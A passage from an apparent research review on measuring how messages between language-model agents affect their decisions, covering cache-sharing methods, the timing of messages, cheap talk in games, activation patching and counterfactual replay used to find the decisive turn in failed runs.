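| KVComm | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 |

A listener may not get the information it needs from the speaker. LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly, KVComm passed on a little, and C2C passed on nothing that the test could detect.

The table also shows how a poorly chosen control can mislead. In C2C, the real cache beat a mismatched cache by only 0.3 points, but its 17-point lead over zeros could be mistaken for successful communication. In LatentMAS, zeros reduced accuracy to about 2%, far below guessing, probably because they disrupted the listener so badly that it often failed to give a valid answer, which counted as wrong. Mismatched caches also fell below guessing, but they did so by misleading the listener. About 64% of its answers matched the answer to the other example's question. The speaker without the private facts gives the best estimate of what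 the listener can do when the message is normal but uninformative.

Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark (GSM8K, ARC-C and the medical exam questions in MedQA), the real LatentMAS cache beat a mismatched one by at most 1.5 points and did slightly worse in three. In all seven, the researchers could rule out a difference larger than 2.8 points, the average gain over text previously reported for LatentMAS. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a mismatched one lowered it by 0.4. With Mistral-Nemo, they found no advantage for the real cache but could not rule out one of 2.8 points.

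So, much as in Pong, the content of the message mattered chiefly when the listener lacked information that the speaker had.

On GSM8K with the 4B model, content about the question added 5.2 points in Zhang and Emu's audit and 1.5 in Cheng and colleagues'. The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth, because Cheng and colleagues had 2,500 answers per condition and Zhang and Emu had 300 with the real message, although the questions also differed. Cheng and colleagues had no condition without a cache, so their audit cannot show whether LatentMAS beats a listener that works alone. Both audits replace the message at one handover and average over questions, so neither can identify when in a longer interaction a message changes what the agent does.

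### When the message arrives

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) varied both the timing and the content of messages. A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and revises it over several passes, so a message can reach it midway. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained a small network that compresses the speaker's internal state into four vectors and feeds them to the listener.

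In one task, the first agent knows which of ten slots to look up, but only the second agent has the table of codes. The first has to ask, and the second has to reply. In the other task, QASC, the agents answer a science question that requires two facts, and each agent has one of them. The researchers compared repeated exchange with a single message just before the listener's final decision. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

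| Task | No message | Repeated exchange | Repeated exchange, mismatched | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a code | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Combine two facts (QASC) | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

A late message fails in the first task because the second agent never learned which code to look up. In QASC, each agent can work on its own fact first, and one late message beat four exchanges by 7 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.6). Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages interfere with this work because they carry half-finished results.

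The content tests are convincing. When the researchers changed an entry in the second agent's table, the first agent gave the new code every time. In QASC, the listener scored 26 points lower with mismatched messages than with no messages, so it clearly acts on their content.

The evidence on timing is less direct because the two schedules differ in both the number and timing of messages. Sending a single message at each possible point would separate the effect of timing from the effect of number. The researchers also replaced all the messages in an exchange together. Replacing them one at a time in the code task should show two critical moments, the question and the reply, but only the reply would immediately affect the agent that gives the answer.

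### The latest message and the whole conversation

The effect of the latest message can be very different from the effect of communicating throughout an interaction. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured both. Cheap talk is free, non-binding communication. Pairs of language models played ten-round games in which each agent chose between A and B. In half of the games, each agent sent the other one sentence before every choice. Communication reduced the rate at which agents changed their choice between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over four models.

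To isolate the latest message, Lorè and colleagues took recorded games with communication and kept the history at each decision fixed. They then changed only the current message and read off the probability of A. If this probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that two independent draws differ is

p + q − 2pq.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, for example, the expected switching rate is 26%. The table gives the reduction in switching, in percentage points:

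| Model | Communication throughout | Latest message against none | Latest message against irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.94 | 21.12 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.75 | 10.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.43 | 5.95 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.40 | 4.93 |

Communication made Granite much steadier over a whole game, but deleting the latest message hardly affected it. The estimated effect was −0.75 (interval −1.54 to 0.00), so if anything the message slightly increased switching. An analyst who looked only at immediate effects would wrongly conclude that Granite ignores the channel.

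Without communication, 83% of Granite's agents and 92% of Qwen's strictly alternated, switching after every round. One plausible explanation for Granite is that early messages prevent this alternation from starting, and the record of steady play then leads the model to continue it. Lorè and colleagues list accumulated interaction, earlier messages and the model's own messages as possible causes, but their experiment cannot separate them. An analyst could delete only the first round's messages, re-run the game and see whether the alternation returns. Deleting all earlier messages from a recorded transcript while keeping the actions would test whether the old messages still have an effect.

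The last column shows that the measured effect of a message depends on what replaces it. The irrelevant text was "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." Presenting it as the partner's message raised expected switching in every model, by about 11 points in Granite. Granite's real messages therefore appear to have a substantial effect when compared with this text, but none when compared with no message. Both figures are correct, but the irrelevant text is not a neutral baseline, because a strange message from a partner can itself affect what the agent does.

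Qwen's switching depended on how the prompt labelled the text as well as on its wording. The same irrelevant sentences reduced switching by 7.4 points when the prompt described them as unrelated text and increased it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner. Qwen's real messages reduced switching by 12.9 points, of which 8.7 came from more decisive probabilities within each round and 4.2 from smaller changes between rounds.

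In a second experiment, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last action and its current message together. The message said the partner would either seek mutual benefit or put its own score first. With Gemma, the selfish message led to 11.9 points more switching than the cooperative one if the partner had just played A, and 24.3 points less if it had played B. Averaging over the two histories would cancel much of the effect. They also report how strongly the history changes the message's effect at each of the nine transitions between rounds. This interaction appears at the start and persists, peaking early for Gemma and Granite and in the middle for Falcon. Each estimate averages over many games, so the results can show which rounds are generally sensitive, but not which round mattered in a particular game.

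### Tracing a message inside the listener

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, followed the effect of a message into the listener's network. They wanted to know how agents correct each other's mistakes and how they reinforce mistakes they share. Their method takes three runs with the same question and earlier conversation:

1. The listener reads the original message, and the researchers record its internal activations and its score for each candidate answer.
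2. They delete the message or shuffle its tokens and record the scores again. The difference is the effect of the message.
3. They keep the message deleted or shuffled, but overwrite some of the listener's activations with those from the first run. If the scores return to their original values, these activations are enough to produce the message's effect.

The researchers overwrite activations only at tokens after the message. The text at these positions is the same in every run, so only the message can make the activations there differ.

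On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, overwriting the listener's activations reproduced over 96% of the answer changes that messages had caused. This is partly expected, because the listener computes its answer from these activations. A more informative comparison used the activation changes caused by a different message, which reproduced only 41% of the answer changes in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B. Much of what the researchers copied was therefore specific to the message, rather than a general sign that some message had arrived.

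Most messages did not change whether the listener's answer was correct. With Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Meng and colleagues used the activation changes to train a program to choose which messages the listener receives, and this program matched or beat the other multi-agent methods in their main comparisons. The method measures each message separately, but it locates the effect in the listener's layers rather than at a point in a long conversation.

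### Finding the decisive turn

Researchers replace one turn of a conversation at a time to find out which turn mattered. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model's own earlier replies. In its conversations, the user reveals a task piece by piece, and models often do worse than when they get the whole task at once. The researchers used recorded replay, with the transcript in place of a hidden state. They replaced one of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", gave the model the recorded user messages that followed, and had it write all its later replies again.

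They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the full task, and obtained 1,440 valid results. On average, replacements at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation did not change the final score. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. Among the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 48.4% had at least one replacement that turned failure into success.

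That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had about six chances per conversation to find a replacement that helped. If each replacement had a 10% chance of rescuing the conversation, regardless of the turn, 47% of six-turn conversations would contain at least one "decisive" turn. Better guides are the share of positions at which a replacement helps and the results of repeating the same replacement. Li and colleagues planned repeats for the strongest replacements in 60 conversations.

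Shortening the transcript could also explain an improvement. To check this, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies at once, either with a single "Acknowledged" each or with enough repetitions of the word to match the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, so shortening explains little of the gain.

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a further difficulty with letting the model write the later turns again. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome. The agent chose badly there but would choose well half the time. Redrawing step 2 makes the run succeed half the time. Redrawing step 1 does too, because the agent then makes a new choice at step 2. Redrawing step 3 never does. The paper therefore picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which here is step 2. This rule works on artificial cases with known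 answers. With enough re-runs, however, even a tiny effect at a late step becomes distinguishable from zero, and the rule would select that step.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. This can differ from the latest such step. If one agent gives a wrong date at step 2 and another could still have caught it at step 5, correcting either step makes the run succeed. A study should specify whether it is looking for the step where the trouble began or the last step at which the failure could have been prevented.

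The replacement must not solve the task by itself, because if an analyst replaces a message with one that contains the answer, almost any turn will look decisive. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a language model reads a failed run and proposes one step to change and one tool call to put there. The system restores the environment to its exact state before that step, runs the new call, and lets the agent continue alone. The score is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The system removes free-text fields such as "reason" and "summary" from the proposed call so that it cannot carry instructions to the agent.

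Deleting a step brings back the problem of unfamiliar input, so *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends resampling the step from the same model. For messages, the closest published procedure may be C3, which the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes. C3 fixes the history before one agent's decision, samples other messages or actions that the agent might have produced, and compares the outcomes.

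Some methods use a language model's judgement instead of re-running anything. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model judges whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. This takes far less computation, but the judgement is not tested by experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that language-model judges name the exact step with at most about 14% accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. Newer methods may do better.

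Researchers apply the same idea to the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a reasoning step with one that contradicts it, then has the model rewrite the later steps and the answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples individual sentences and scores them with a KL divergence, which gives something close to a sensitivity curve for a line of reasoning. In two models, sentences used for planning or managing uncertainty mattered more than those used for calculating or recalling facts.

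The main studies differ in what they can locate:

| Study | What the researchers change | What the result can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Emu | The cache at one handover | No moment; an average over questions |
| Cheng and colleagues | The cache at one handover | No moment; an average over questions |
| Gazzaev and colleagues | All messages in an exchange, or the schedule | The better of two schedules, on average |
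| Lorè and colleagues | The current message in each round | Sensitive rounds, averaged over games |
| Meng and colleagues | One message, then activations | An effect inside the listener's network |
| Li and colleagues | One of the model's own replies | A turn in a particular conversation |
| *Causal Agent Replay* | One step of a run | A step in a particular run |
| *Thought Anchors* | One sentence of reasoning | A sentence in a particular line of reasoning |

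None of these studies plots a sensitivity score for every message that one language model sends another in a single conversation. Lorè and colleagues come close. They scored 38,400 decisions with and without the current message, and could plot single games from the same data.

For a conversation with 20 messages, an analyst could have the speaker write five alternatives to each message from the same transcript. Reading only the listener's next choice between A and B would take 20 · 6 = 120 predictions, including those for the original messages. Continuing the conversation ten times from each version would take 1,200 continuations, and those from the original messages would show how much the outcome varies by chance. The analyst could use the 120 predictions to help decide where to start, but Granite's results are a reason to run some continuations from the early messages even if their immediate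 scores are close to zero.
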